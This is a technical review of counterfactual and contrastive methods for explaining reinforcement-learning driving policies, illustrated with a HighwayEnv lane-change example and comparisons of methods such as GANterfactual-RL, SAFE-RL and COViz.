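# Explaining reinforcement-learning driving policies with counterfactual and contrastive methods

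## Learned driving policies and the question "why this rather than that?"

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In driving, the result is a policy, a learned rule that maps what the vehicle observes to an action or to a probability for each available action. The policy is usually a neural network with hundreds of thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and its output does not include a reason for the action. An engineer or crash investigator who wants to know why the car changed lanes has to find the reason some other way.

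Counterfactual and contrastive methods try to explain a driving policy's decisions by changing one thing, such as the position of another car, the chosen action or the reward used in training, and showing what differs as a result. The approach borrows from the philosophy of explanation, where writers argued long before the current wave of machine learning that people who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind.

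### A lane change in HighwayEnv

Reinforcement learning researchers widely use HighwayEnv, a small simulator that Edouard Leurent released in 2018. By default, it has a straight four-lane road, 50 other vehicles, and one decision per second (Farama Foundation, *Highway*). The vehicle that the policy drives is called the ego vehicle. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the simulator as HighJax, a differentiable version, and sets out its rules in full.

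Formally, the task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The state is everything that determines what can happen next, including the temperament of the other simulated drivers. The policy receives only an observation, which in HighJax is a table of five rows and five columns. The first row describes the ego vehicle and the others describe the four closest vehicles ahead. The columns hold presence (1 for a real vehicle, 0 for an empty row), position along and across the road, and speed in those two directions. The Farama Foundation's *Observations* page explains that the simulator can give the other vehicles' positions and speeds relative to the ego vehicle, and HighJax does so.

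The five actions are LEFT and RIGHT, which change the target lane, FASTER and SLOWER, which change the target speed, and IDLE, which leaves both alone. Simple controllers then steer and accelerate the car. HighJax allows target speeds of 20, 25 and 30 m/s. According to the Farama Foundation's *Actions* page, an action that is impossible at that moment, such as LEFT in the leftmost lane, counts as IDLE.

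Now take an invented situation, simple enough to work out by hand. The ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s in the second lane from the left. A car 20 m ahead in the same lane drives at 20 m/s. The left lane is free. The policy picks LEFT rather than SLOWER. With lanes 4 m wide, and distance along the road counted from the ego vehicle's present position, the first two rows of the observation look like this before the simulator rescales them:

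| Vehicle | Presence | Along road (m) | Across road (m) | Speed along (m/s) | Speed across (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 1 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 0 |
| Car ahead | 1 | 20 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

The relative speed of −5 means the gap shrinks by five metres every second, so the ego vehicle has about four seconds to act.

The reward at each step in HighJax is

r = −1 × (collision) + 0.4 × (normalised speed) + 0.1 × (normalised lane)

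Normalised speed rises from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s, and normalised lane rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost. At 25 m/s in the second lane from the left, the speed term is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the lane term is 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.033, so the ego vehicle currently earns 0.233 per step. By default, HighwayEnv rescales rewards to between 0 and 1, which turns 0.233 into 0.822. The rescaling adds about 0.67 for every step survived, so the vehicle loses more reward if it crashes and ends the episode.

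A policy that maximised only the next reward would never choose LEFT here. The source code from the Farama Foundation computes the lane term from the target lane, so the choice costs 0.033 at once. What training maximises is the return, the sum of all future rewards with each one shrunk by a further factor of γ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its original value. For simplicity, we assume that changes of lane and speed take effect within one step. A car that moves left and holds 25 m/s then earns 0.2 per step, for a return of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.0. A car that slows to 20 m/s and stays behind earns 0.033 per step, for a return of 0.33.

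The Q-value of SLOWER differs from the return for staying behind. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the discounted reward expected after taking action a in state s, with the policy making every later decision. A policy that tends to overtake would brake for one second (reward 0.033), change lane at 20 m/s (reward 0), then return to 25 m/s and earn 0.2 per step from then on. Its discounted return would be 0.033 + 0 + 0.81 × 2.0 = 1.65. The Q-values of LEFT and SLOWER therefore differ by 0.35, while the plans "overtake" and "stay behind" differ by 1.67. The smaller figure is the return lost by braking for one second, and it is easy to misread as the return lost by not overtaking. Some algorithms do not produce Q-values. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trained the HighJax agent, learns action probabilities and an estimate of V(s), the return expected from a state before the next action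 is chosen.

The weights in the reward affect what a policy learns. In the training run that Rachum and colleagues describe, the agent first learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.37 in the first million steps and to 0.85 by the fourth million. It then learned to speed up. It crashed more often, but its return still rose because the extra speed added more reward than the extra collisions took away.

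### Where developers train driving policies this way

HighwayEnv is much simpler than the systems that companies and larger laboratories build. Much recent work relies on self-play, in which copies of one policy drive many or all of the vehicles in a scene. According to *TerraZero* (2026), self-play is attractive because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, so the exercises become harder without anyone having to design them. The best-known case is Gigaflow, which trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, according to *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

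Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's recipe on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put a policy into a real car. Their training simulator reduces the world to objects such as vehicles and lane lines. They tested the policies in CARLA, a photorealistic simulator that models roads in detail but runs too slowly for training on this scale. On one set of CARLA routes, their two models reached driving scores of 30 and 29, against 93 for Gigaflow. One of the faults they found shows why people want explanations. The policy sometimes swung into the oncoming lane to go round a red stop line, because the reward penalised crossing the line but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. *DriveZero* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single ego vehicle among recorded and rule-driven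 traffic.

A second use of reinforcement learning is to correct models that first learned by imitating human drivers. These models train mostly on situations that competent drivers get into. When they drive by themselves, their small errors lead them into situations their training never covered, where they may drive badly. *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes such models with reinforcement learning in closed loop, meaning that the policy's actions change what it observes next. The paper reports gains for three kinds of model on Bench2Drive, a test suite that runs in CARLA.

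Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) confirms that the company uses reinforcement learning to train the software that drives its cars on public roads. By then, its fleet had covered well over 100 million miles without a human driver. Waymo trains the software in a simulator, alongside a separate model, the Critic, that evaluates the driving. It then compresses the large trained model into a smaller one that fits in the car, where another layer checks each trajectory the model proposes. The cause of a car's action may therefore lie in the learned policy, the compression, or the checking layer, and an explanation of the policy alone could miss it.

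### Fact and foil

The explanation for why the ego vehicle went left depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind. The slower car ahead explains why the policy chose LEFT rather than IDLE, since carrying on would have meant a crash in about four seconds. It doesn't explain why the policy chose LEFT rather than SLOWER, because braking would also have avoided the crash. The policy chose LEFT over SLOWER because the left lane was free and the reward increases with speed.

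The action taken is the fact, and the alternative the questioner has in mind is the foil. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why it struck India rather than other countries with the same drought. The government's failure to store food might explain that. Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation should cite a cause that made the difference, meaning one that is present in the history of the fact and has nothing corresponding to it in the case of the foil. His earlier essay *Contrastive Explanation* points out that we can know a cause without knowing what caused it, so someone can correctly cite the free lane without being able to say how the network's weights came to respond to it.

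The case for treating this idea as a design requirement for AI rests largely on Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a long review of philosophy and psychology. Miller concludes that people select a few of an event's many causes, and that the implied foil guides the selection. The review also reports an eye-tracking experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues in which participants judged whether one ball had caused another to pass through a gate. Their eyes followed the path that the second ball would have taken without the collision. The experiment is evidence about how people judge causes in a simple physical scene, but it did not test whether a generated contrast helps people understand a car's behavior.

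Lipton's account works best with two real cases to compare, such as two patients of whom only one fell ill. This limits its use for driving, because the ego vehicle cannot both change lanes and brake at the same moment, so the foil never happened. Lipton suggests that we would ideally compare a case with itself in a nearby possible world, but settle for a similar real case because we cannot observe other worlds. A simulator partly removes this obstacle, since one can save the state, return to it, and try the other action.

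### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers use "counterfactual" for two different operations. The first comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which concerns people subject to automated decisions. Its example is a loan applicant who was turned down on an income of £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. In general, the explanation is that the model gave its output because certain inputs had certain values, and would have given a particular different output if those inputs had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal explanation uses the smallest change that produces the different output. For the lane change, one would edit the observation table until the policy's choice flips from LEFT to SLOWER, which might take only adding a car alongside in the left lane. The edited table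 is a counterfactual state. This procedure requires only a policy that one can query. Because no time passes and no traffic moves, it shows what the policy responds to but not how traffic behaves. Wachter and colleagues also doubt that the single closest change is always the most useful one, and often prefer to offer several.

The second meaning comes from the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Miller summarises the version that Pearl developed with Joseph Halpern. In a causal model, outside factors set some variables, which together form the context, and definite functions of these determine the rest. Answering a counterfactual question means keeping the context of what actually happened, undoing one event, and working out the consequences. For example, if the ego vehicle had braked at that second, in that episode, with those other drivers, would the car behind have run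 into it? Miller separates this from the weaker question of what braking tends to lead to, which requires only simulating a change. The stronger question takes careful work to answer even in simulation. Wei and colleagues restore the saved state and every vehicle's memory, and they feed the same random draws to each alternative continuation so that outcomes do not differ through luck. On a real road, investigators do not have the full context and must infer it.

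Lipton distinguishes between forward and backward counterfactuals. The forward question, "If the car had braked, what would have followed?", goes from cause to effect. The backward question, "If the car had braked, what would have been different beforehand?", goes from effect to cause, and Lipton agrees with the philosopher David Lewis that such questions are far vaguer. One way to make the backward question answerable is to search for the nearest input that would have led the policy to brake, but someone has to decide what "nearest" means.

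Writers often blur a third term, "contrastive," with the other two. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes counterfactual explanations, which explore small input changes that lead to another outcome, from contrastive ones, which clarify the difference between two outcomes. The distinction fades when a model has only two possible outputs, but it matters with five actions, because an edit that turns LEFT into IDLE doesn't explain why the policy chose LEFT rather than SLOWER.

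### What one can change

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the loan-style definition does not carry over as it stands. A loan decision is a single mapping from inputs to an output. A driving action belongs to a sequence, and it can depend on goals, plans and the balance between speed, safety and comfort as much as on the present scene. That widens the choice of what to vary:

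| What changes | The question it puts to the lane change |
|---|---|
| The scene | What would the policy have to observe in order to choose SLOWER? |
| The action | What would have followed if the ego vehicle had braked? |
| The other road users | Would it have moved left if the car ahead had been doing 25 m/s? |
| The reward | Would a policy trained with less weight on speed have stayed in its lane? |
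| The policy | What is the smallest adjustment that would make it brake here? |
| The training record | Which past experiences pushed it towards LEFT? |

In a case as small as this one, editing the scene takes at most a few thousand queries to a trained network, whereas changing the reward may mean training again from the start. The methods in the last three rows of the table suit habits better than single decisions. For habits, Rachum and colleagues propose a behaviour measure, a number for how strongly a policy shows a pattern such as tailgating. Every method in the table can give a persuasive but wrong answer, so the answer's fidelity, meaning whether it is true of the policy, needs a separate test.

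## Changing the scene: what would the policy have to see to act differently?

Finding the closest observation on which the policy would have braked instead of moving left is an optimisation problem. If the policy picks action a in state s and the foil is a′, the counterfactual state s′ is the solution of

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′

where π(s′) is the action the policy picks in s′ and d measures the distance between two states. It is awkward to search under a hard condition like π(s′) = a′, so many methods follow Wachter and colleagues and turn it into a penalty:

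L(s′) = λ × (penalty for not choosing a′) + d(s, s′)

The number λ sets how much a switch to the foil counts relative to staying close to s. A typical search raises λ step by step until the policy switches. If λ stays too low, the search returns scenes that hardly differ from the original, and the policy acts as before. In *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023) tested a PPO agent in HighwayEnv and found that cutting λ from 0.99 to 0.1 reduced the share of edited scenes that produced the foil from 97 to 22 per cent.

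### Editing the observation table

The observation table in the lane-change example has only 25 entries, so one can follow the search by hand. Suppose the third row describes a car in the lane to the right, 5 m ahead of the ego vehicle and driving at the same speed. The last two rows are empty, which means they hold zeros. The foil is SLOWER, and here are three edits that a search might try:

| Edit | Entries changed | Distance (unscaled) | Likely action |
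|---|---|---|---|
| Add a car in the left lane, 5 m ahead, at the same speed | 3 | 6.5 | SLOWER |
| Move the right-hand car into the left lane | 1 | 8 | RIGHT |
| Change "presence" in an empty row from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | Hard to predict |

Adding a car on the left blocks the only free lane, so a sensible policy would brake. Moving the right-hand car to the left changes only one entry, but it opens the right lane, and the policy could overtake there. That edit would help answer a different question, "why LEFT rather than RIGHT?" Changing only the presence entry is the smallest edit, and it puts a second car exactly where the ego vehicle is. The policy might well brake, but that scene could not occur on a real road. A useful counterfactual state must therefore be plausible as well as close to the original.

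The ranking also depends on the units, because the distances above mix metres with a yes-or-no entry. If all positions are divided by 100, the distances become 1.00, 0.08 and 1.00, and moving the right-hand car goes from the largest edit to the smallest.

### Why the same search produces noise on images

Many policies receive images instead of a table. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) explains HighwayEnv policies that take in four greyscale images of 128 × 512 pixels each, or 262,144 numbers in total. With that many inputs, the smallest change that flips the action is usually unrelated to traffic.

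Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, describe how the search collapses into an adversarial attack, a tiny perturbation that changes a network's output while the picture looks the same to a person. A simple attack shifts every pixel by the same small amount η, up or down, whichever favours the foil. To a first approximation, the foil's score then rises by

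η × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

where gᵢ is the score's sensitivity to pixel i. The sum grows with the number of pixels, although no pixel moves by more than η. If one step of brightness in one pixel shifts the score by just 0.0001, then one step in all 262,144 pixels shifts it by about 26. The resulting image meets both demands of the objective, since the policy picks the foil and the image has barely changed. It tells an engineer that the network is fragile, but not which car mattered.

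Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, ran into this problem with agents that play Atari games. They tried an existing pixel-level method with a wide range of settings, but the images it produced were either identical to the originals or full of speckles they call "snow".

Stacked frames make counterfactual states even harder to generate. A single image doesn't show speed, so these policies usually receive several recent frames together, such as the last four. The frames in a counterfactual state must be consistent, with every car moving between them at a believable speed. A car added only to the newest frame would appear too suddenly to be realistic.

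### Generating a scene instead of searching for one

Researchers responded by training a second network to generate images that look like they came from the simulator. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts only five methods that explain a policy through counterfactual states.

Olson and colleagues moved the search away from the pixels. They split the trained policy network in two. The first part compresses the image into 256 numbers, and the last layer turns those numbers into action probabilities. Many combinations of the 256 numbers correspond to no real game image, so a further network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, maps them into a smaller space with fewer such gaps. Starting from the point z₀ that represents the current image, the method looks for a point z that minimises

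‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′))

where p(a′) is the foil's probability at z. The second term falls as the foil becomes more likely. A generator then draws the new image from two inputs, the new action probabilities and a separate encoding of the scene. Training strips that encoding of anything that predicts the action, which forces the generator to rely on the probabilities for whatever bears on the choice. The images helped non-experts to pick out a deliberately flawed agent.

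The method is weakest at the last step because, as Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) note in *GANterfactual-RL*, nothing in the generator's training directly requires the policy to pick the foil on the finished image. When they tested the method on five Atari agents, it succeeded in 17 to 28 per cent of cases.

Their own method treats the task as image translation, the technique that turns photographs of horses into zebras. Images on which the policy picks LEFT form one domain, images on which it picks SLOWER form another, and a generative adversarial network learns to translate between them. Its generator produces images, while its discriminator learns to tell them from real ones and to predict the policy's action. The generator is penalized when the discriminator identifies its images as fake, when the predicted action differs from the foil, and when translating an image to the foil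 and back fails to restore the original. Because the discriminator's prediction stands in for the policy, the method doesn't need access to the policy's internals.

On the same five agents, it produced the foil in 46 to 70 per cent of cases. Part of the gain came from cleaner training data. Huber and colleagues removed duplicates, dropped moves the agent had made at random, and balanced the number of images per action. Without these steps, success for one Pacman agent fell from 59 to 45 per cent. In a user study, the images also helped people understand what different agents were pursuing.

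However, the method generates only one frame and copies it four times before passing it to the policy, so nothing moves between frames. That may do little harm in some games, but a driving policy that infers speed from the stacked frames would receive a scene in which no car gains on any other.

### Searching over vehicles instead of pixels

The 2023 framework by Samadi and colleagues searches a list of vehicle positions and speeds instead of images. It first trains a "teacher" policy on stacked images, then trains a much smaller "student" network to reproduce the teacher's choices from the list, a process called policy distillation. On HighwayEnv's highway and roundabout, the students earned between 83 and 102 per cent of their teachers' reward. The penalty search runs on the student's list, as it did on the observation table above. Finally, the framework draws the edited list as images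 and checks that the teacher also picks the foil.

The edits passed this check in 87 to 97 per cent of highway cases and 61 to 87 per cent of roundabout cases, depending on the agent, and altered less than 2 per cent of the pixels. Samadi and colleagues write that the framework guarantees plausible scenes. That seems too strong, because the objective contains only the foil and the distance, and neither prevents two cars from occupying the same place. The check also confirms only that the edit changes the teacher's action. The search found the nearest edit for the student, so a smaller edit might have changed the teacher's action.

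Counterfactual states lie close to the boundary between two actions, so a large collection of them traces where a policy changes its mind. Samadi and colleagues converted theirs into times to collision, the number of seconds before the ego vehicle would hit a given car if neither changed speed. They then fitted a decision tree and read off if-then rules. Two of the rules for the PPO agent on the highway are:

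| Action | Car on the left | Car ahead | Car on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGHT | under 7.34 s | under 5.96 s | under 9.64 s |
| LEFT | under 10.48 s | under 4.23 s | under 3.5 s |

Rules like these are easy to read, but this pair cannot be complete. With 5 seconds on the left, 4 ahead and 3 on the right, both rules apply but prescribe opposite actions. A decision tree gives one answer for each case, so the published rules must omit some conditions. Both also set only upper limits, so neither covers a free left lane, an obvious reason to move left. Samadi and colleagues acknowledge that the rules simplify considerably.

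### SAFE-RL

The distillation framework needs a simulator that supplies vehicle lists as well as images. With SAFE-RL, Samadi and colleagues went back to generating images but discouraged changes outside the regions that the policy responds to.

The researchers first run a trained policy in the simulator. For every decision, they store the four greyscale frames, a colour copy of the newest one, the action, and a saliency map, which is a heat map that gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 according to its influence on the network. They compute the map with Eigen-CAM, which extracts the dominant pattern of activity from the network's image-processing layers. The map depends only on the scene, so it highlights the same regions whether the question is about braking or moving right.

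The generator receives the frames, the map and the foil. It produces new image content together with a mask, and the finished frames take the new content where the mask is strong and keep the original pixels elsewhere. It also predicts what the saliency map of the edited scene will look like. A discriminator learns to tell generated frames from stored ones. Five terms shape what the generator learns:

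| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | Frames that the discriminator can tell from real ones |
| Classification | A low probability of the foil when the policy itself receives the edited frames |
| Reconstruction | Failure to restore the original scene when the generator translates back to the original action |
| Fuse | Changes to pixels to which the saliency map gives a low value |
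| Saliency prediction | A gap between the predicted saliency map and the one that Eigen-CAM computes for the edited scene |

Samadi and colleagues tested the last two terms, fuse and saliency prediction, by removing them for a deep Q-network (DQN) agent on the highway. A DQN learns Q-values and picks the action with the highest. With neither term, 77 per cent of the edits produced the foil, and the edits changed 78 per cent of the pixels. Adding only the fuse term cut the changed pixels to 55 per cent but raised success only to 81 per cent. Adding only the saliency prediction term raised success to 95 per cent but barely affected how many pixels changed. With both terms, success reached 100 per cent and the edits changed 58 per cent of the pixels.

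The design inherits any faults in the saliency map. If the map misses a car that affects the decision, the fuse term discourages the generator from changing that car. Olson and colleagues cite earlier work in which some saliency techniques gave the same maps even after researchers had randomised the network's parameters.

### How the methods score

Validity, proximity and sparsity are three of the five measures that recur in this literature. Validity is the share of generated states on which the policy picks the foil. Samadi and colleagues define proximity as the average size of the change in pixel values and sparsity as the percentage of pixels that change. Lower is better for both. Huber and colleagues reverse both scales, so higher is better and 1 is a perfect score. Readers who compare the papers can easily mistake a good result for a bad one.

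The other two measures concern realism. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. A pretrained image network converts every image into a list of features, and the FID is the distance between the two sets' means μ and covariances Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) also uses a network's features, but it compares each edited image with its own original to approximate how different the two would look to a person. Lower scores are better for both metrics.

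These are the results for the DQN agent on the highway:

| Method | Validity | Sparsity | Proximity | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 99.8% | 99.3% | 12.99 | 2.05 | 0.405 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 73.9% | 79.5% | 2.74 | 1.35 | 0.127 |
| Policy distillation | 87.4% | 1.8% | 1.26 | 0.002 | 0.258 |
| SAFE-RL | 100% | 57.9% | 1.56 | 1.28 | 0.049 |

SAFE-RL has the highest validity, but its edits alter more than half the pixels, which is sparse only compared with the other image generators. Policy distillation changes far fewer pixels because it redraws only the cars that moved. The SAFE-RL paper does not include policy distillation in its comparison, so that row comes from the 2023 paper. The 2023 paper reports the same figures for the two older methods but a smaller image size, so the comparison is approximate.

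SAFE-RL does worse in other tests. Its validity on the roundabout was 60 per cent for an agent trained with A2C, though GANterfactual-RL reached only 28 per cent there and the method by Olson and colleagues failed to train. On Ms Pacman with a DQN agent, SAFE-RL reached about 42 per cent. The older method scored 100 per cent on that game, but Samadi and colleagues found that it kept producing the same scenes. A generator can reach perfect validity by memorising one image that always triggers the foil, and even a high score achieved without memorising does not show that the edit matches the policy's actual reason.

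The comparisons are shaky, because Samadi and colleagues reran the older methods and got very different results from Huber and colleagues. GANterfactual-RL beat the method by Olson and colleagues on every Pacman and Space Invaders agent in Huber and colleagues' tests. It lost to that method on every agent in both games when Samadi and colleagues tested it, with validity of 25 to 41 per cent against the other method's 71 to 100 per cent. The agents, training data and settings differed, and apparently they matter as much as the choice of method. Samadi and colleagues also state that users of the older method cannot choose the foil, although its objective includes a′ as a free choice.

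In the roundabout scenario, GANterfactual-RL changed every pixel of the DQN agent's input, but only slightly, with a proximity score of 0.014 against 0.892 for SAFE-RL. These changes flipped the action to the foil in 82 per cent of cases. An adversarial attack can look like this too, and it would also get a good proximity score. But the generator redraws the whole image, so slight colour shifts everywhere could accompany one meaningful edit, and the published examples do show cars fading or moving off the road. Undoing the smallest changes and querying the policy again could show which explanation is right.

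The SAFE-RL paper's own examples look more sensible. When the DQN agent had chosen FASTER, the generator changed the action to LEFT by placing cars ahead and on the right, and to RIGHT by placing them ahead and on the left. To get SLOWER, it surrounded the ego vehicle with cars in all lanes. Samadi and colleagues conclude that the policy is rational. The scenes are consistent with that conclusion, but they do not show that every added car was necessary. Removing the cars one at a time would show which ones made the policy brake.

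A realistic scene may also be unreachable from the present situation. *RACCER* (2023) searches only states that a sequence of actions can reach. It outperformed GANterfactual-RL even on the image-based measures that GANterfactual-RL is trained to optimise, though GANterfactual-RL can produce an answer for any foil. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) trains a model on time-reversed experience. The user names a foil, and the model generates an earlier state in which that action would fit.

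### Camera images and diffusion models

HighwayEnv draws cars as coloured rectangles, which are much easier to edit than a street photograph. Most work on photographs explains classifiers that label a single image "stop" or "go", not policies that drive. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) summarises two of the best-known methods, STEEX and OCTET. STEEX uses a pretrained generator to change the style of a scene while keeping its layout. OCTET treats the scene as a set of objects and can also move them, which suits driving better because a car's position often matters more than its colour.

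Most newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. These methods add noise to the photograph until some detail disappears, then remove it in steps while the classifier's gradient pulls the result towards the foil. Because the model has learned what real photographs look like, it tends to smooth away adversarial speckle. One such method, ACE, starts from an adversarial attack and uses the diffusion model to turn it into a visible change, according to *FiRe* (2026). Speed has been a problem, and Oueslati and colleagues report that an early method, DiME, needs around 1,800 steps for each image.

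Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, let the edit affect only the pixels with the largest gradients and recompute that region at every step. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, similarly use a visual explanation to choose the region, much as SAFE-RL does. On BDD100K, a collection of street scenes, Guo and colleagues compared several methods on a classifier that chooses between driving forward and slowing down:

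| Method | Validity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 99.5% | 58.8 |
| DiME | 90.5% | 7.9 |
| ACE | 99.9% | 1.0 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 3.2 |

Validity is easier to achieve with only two possible outputs than with five actions. Guo and colleagues also warn that FID can mislead when large parts of an image stay the same, and that nobody has a set of correct counterfactuals to check against.

Even so, these edits can reveal that a model relies on the wrong cues. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a classifier that switched from "stop" to "move" after an edit removed the red lights and added motion blur. Blur is a sign that the car is already moving, so the classifier may have learned to recognise what the human driver was doing instead of what the road required. However, the edits also changed most of the image, and the paper concludes that driving scenes need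 methods designed for them.

In 2026, researchers began to apply image editing to complete driving policies, but they reversed the procedure by choosing the edit first and then measuring how the planned path changes. This avoids a search that could drift into adversarial noise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a vision-language model proposes at most one change to the front-camera image, a diffusion editor draws it, and the planner runs again with all other inputs fixed.

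*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) erased pedestrians from real camera frames and compared the plans that six published policies made with and without them. At least two of the six, DiffusionDriveV2 and AutoVLA, were trained partly with reinforcement learning. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in every original frame but in only 8.5 per cent of the edited ones. As a control, the paper also darkened and tinted the original frames to resemble night, which should not alter the correct path. Erasing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as the lighting change did. DiffusionDriveV2 and AutoVLA had the two highest ratios, but six policies are too few to attribute this to reinforcement learning, since they also differ in many other ways.

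They then looked at 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of the person's recorded path. The pedestrian's presence shifted the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of them. Most of the recorded cars were standing still, so the researchers had set the policies' input speed to 4 or 8 m/s, and this mismatch with the camera images might itself have disrupted the planning. At the recorded speeds, 53 cases met the same one-metre criterion, and the policy avoided the pedestrian in one of them.

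## Changing the action: what would have happened next?

An engineer who asks why the ego vehicle moved left rather than braking may want to know how things would have gone if it had braked. With a simulator, one can find out by trying it:

1. Save the complete state of the simulator at the moment of the decision.
2. Let the policy carry out its own choice, LEFT, and drive on for a fixed number of steps.
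3. Restore the saved state.
4. Force the foil, SLOWER, for one step, then let the policy drive for the remaining steps.
5. Compare the two futures.

A counterfactual rollout is the future that begins with the forced action. The simulator's rules produce every state in it, so cars cannot appear from nowhere as they can in an edited observation. But the rollout is only as realistic as the simulated drivers. If the simulated car behind always brakes in time, no rollout will show it hitting the ego vehicle.

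### COViz

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, turned this operation into a method called COViz and applied it to policies trained in HighwayEnv. The foil is the policy's second-best action, which they assume is the most informative alternative for non-experts, but it may not be the one the questioner has in mind. In the lane-change example, the second-best action might be IDLE, because the car could still change lanes a second later, and a video about IDLE would not show what braking leads to. The algorithm has a setting for other foils, including one the user picks, but the paper leaves those for future work.

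COViz runs the policy for 200 episodes. At every state it forces the foil, records the next seven states, reloads the simulator and continues with the policy's own action. An 80-step episode therefore needs 560 extra simulated steps. COViz then pairs each counterfactual rollout with the states that followed the policy's own action. The viewer sees a short video in which a red rectangle, representing the car that took the foil, moves away from the real car. Seven steps is a compromise, because a shorter rollout might end before any difference showed, and in a longer one later decisions would matter more than the one in question.

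Nobody can watch a video for every state, so COViz ranks the states by

importance = |V(end of fact) − V(end of foil)|

where V is the return the policy expects from the last state of each future. The viewer sees the four highest-ranked pairs. The ranking relies on the policy's own estimates, so if training left the policy with a poor estimate of how dangerous tailgating is, the ranking may miss exactly the states that an engineer needs to see.

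The main weakness of COViz, which Amitai and colleagues acknowledge, is that it forces only one action, which the policy can often undo at once. In the earlier calculation, the car brakes for one second, changes lane at 20 m/s and then returns to 25 m/s. After seven seconds, it is in the same lane and at the same speed as the car that moved left immediately, only 10 m further back. If the road is clear, V is 2.0 for both cars and the importance score is zero. Yet the second of braking reduced the return by 0.35, which the score does not reflect because it excludes the rewards collected along the way.

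When the researchers tried ranking states by the gap between the Q-values of different actions, the policies had such a strong incentive to return to their original path that the two futures looked almost identical. The paper suggests forcing a whole sequence of actions instead.

### Comparing two plans

An older method allowed longer foils. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) lets the user ask about a plan. In a small grid world with traps, a forest and a monster, the user can ask why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it meets a wall and then up. The equivalent question about the lane change would be "why overtake rather than stay behind the slower car?"

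The method turns the user's plan into a second policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values:

Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_user(s, a)

Here Q_user is learned in simulation, where the agent receives extra reward for following the user's plan. The extra reward is multiplied by exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the state in question, so the second policy gradually returns to the learned behaviour. A larger σ makes the user's plan last longer. The second policy can still depart from the plan when another action yields more reward in the long run. For example, a car told to stay behind a slower one could swerve to avoid a crash.

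The published formula for the extra reward seems to contain a sign error. It subtracts the reward for the learned action from the reward for the user's action, so the result is negative whenever the learned action has the higher reward. A negative extra reward would push the second policy away from the user's plan, although according to the text the extra reward should make up for the difference.

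The method then simulates both policies and translates the results into terms that people understand. Classifiers label each state, for instance as "next to a trap", and each action's outcome, which the designer has marked as good or bad. The explanation lists what appears in one future but not in the other. For the lane change, it might list a clear road and a higher speed for overtaking, and several seconds of close following for staying behind.

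Van der Waa and colleagues get a single future for each policy by following the most probable transition at every step. This would be a serious flaw in driving. If moving left carried a 10 per cent risk of collision, the most probable future would contain no collision, and the explanation would omit the best reason for not moving left. They mention modelling all the possible transitions as an alternative. The 82 participants in their pilot survey tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to explanations of a single action, but the survey did not include a driving task.

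### Why a Q-value does not reveal the expected future

A rollout shows what a policy does in the simulator now, but the Q-values behind its choices came from training, where the traffic or the mix of experiences may have been different. Very different futures can have the same Q-value, so a Q-value alone is not enough to work out which future it stands for.

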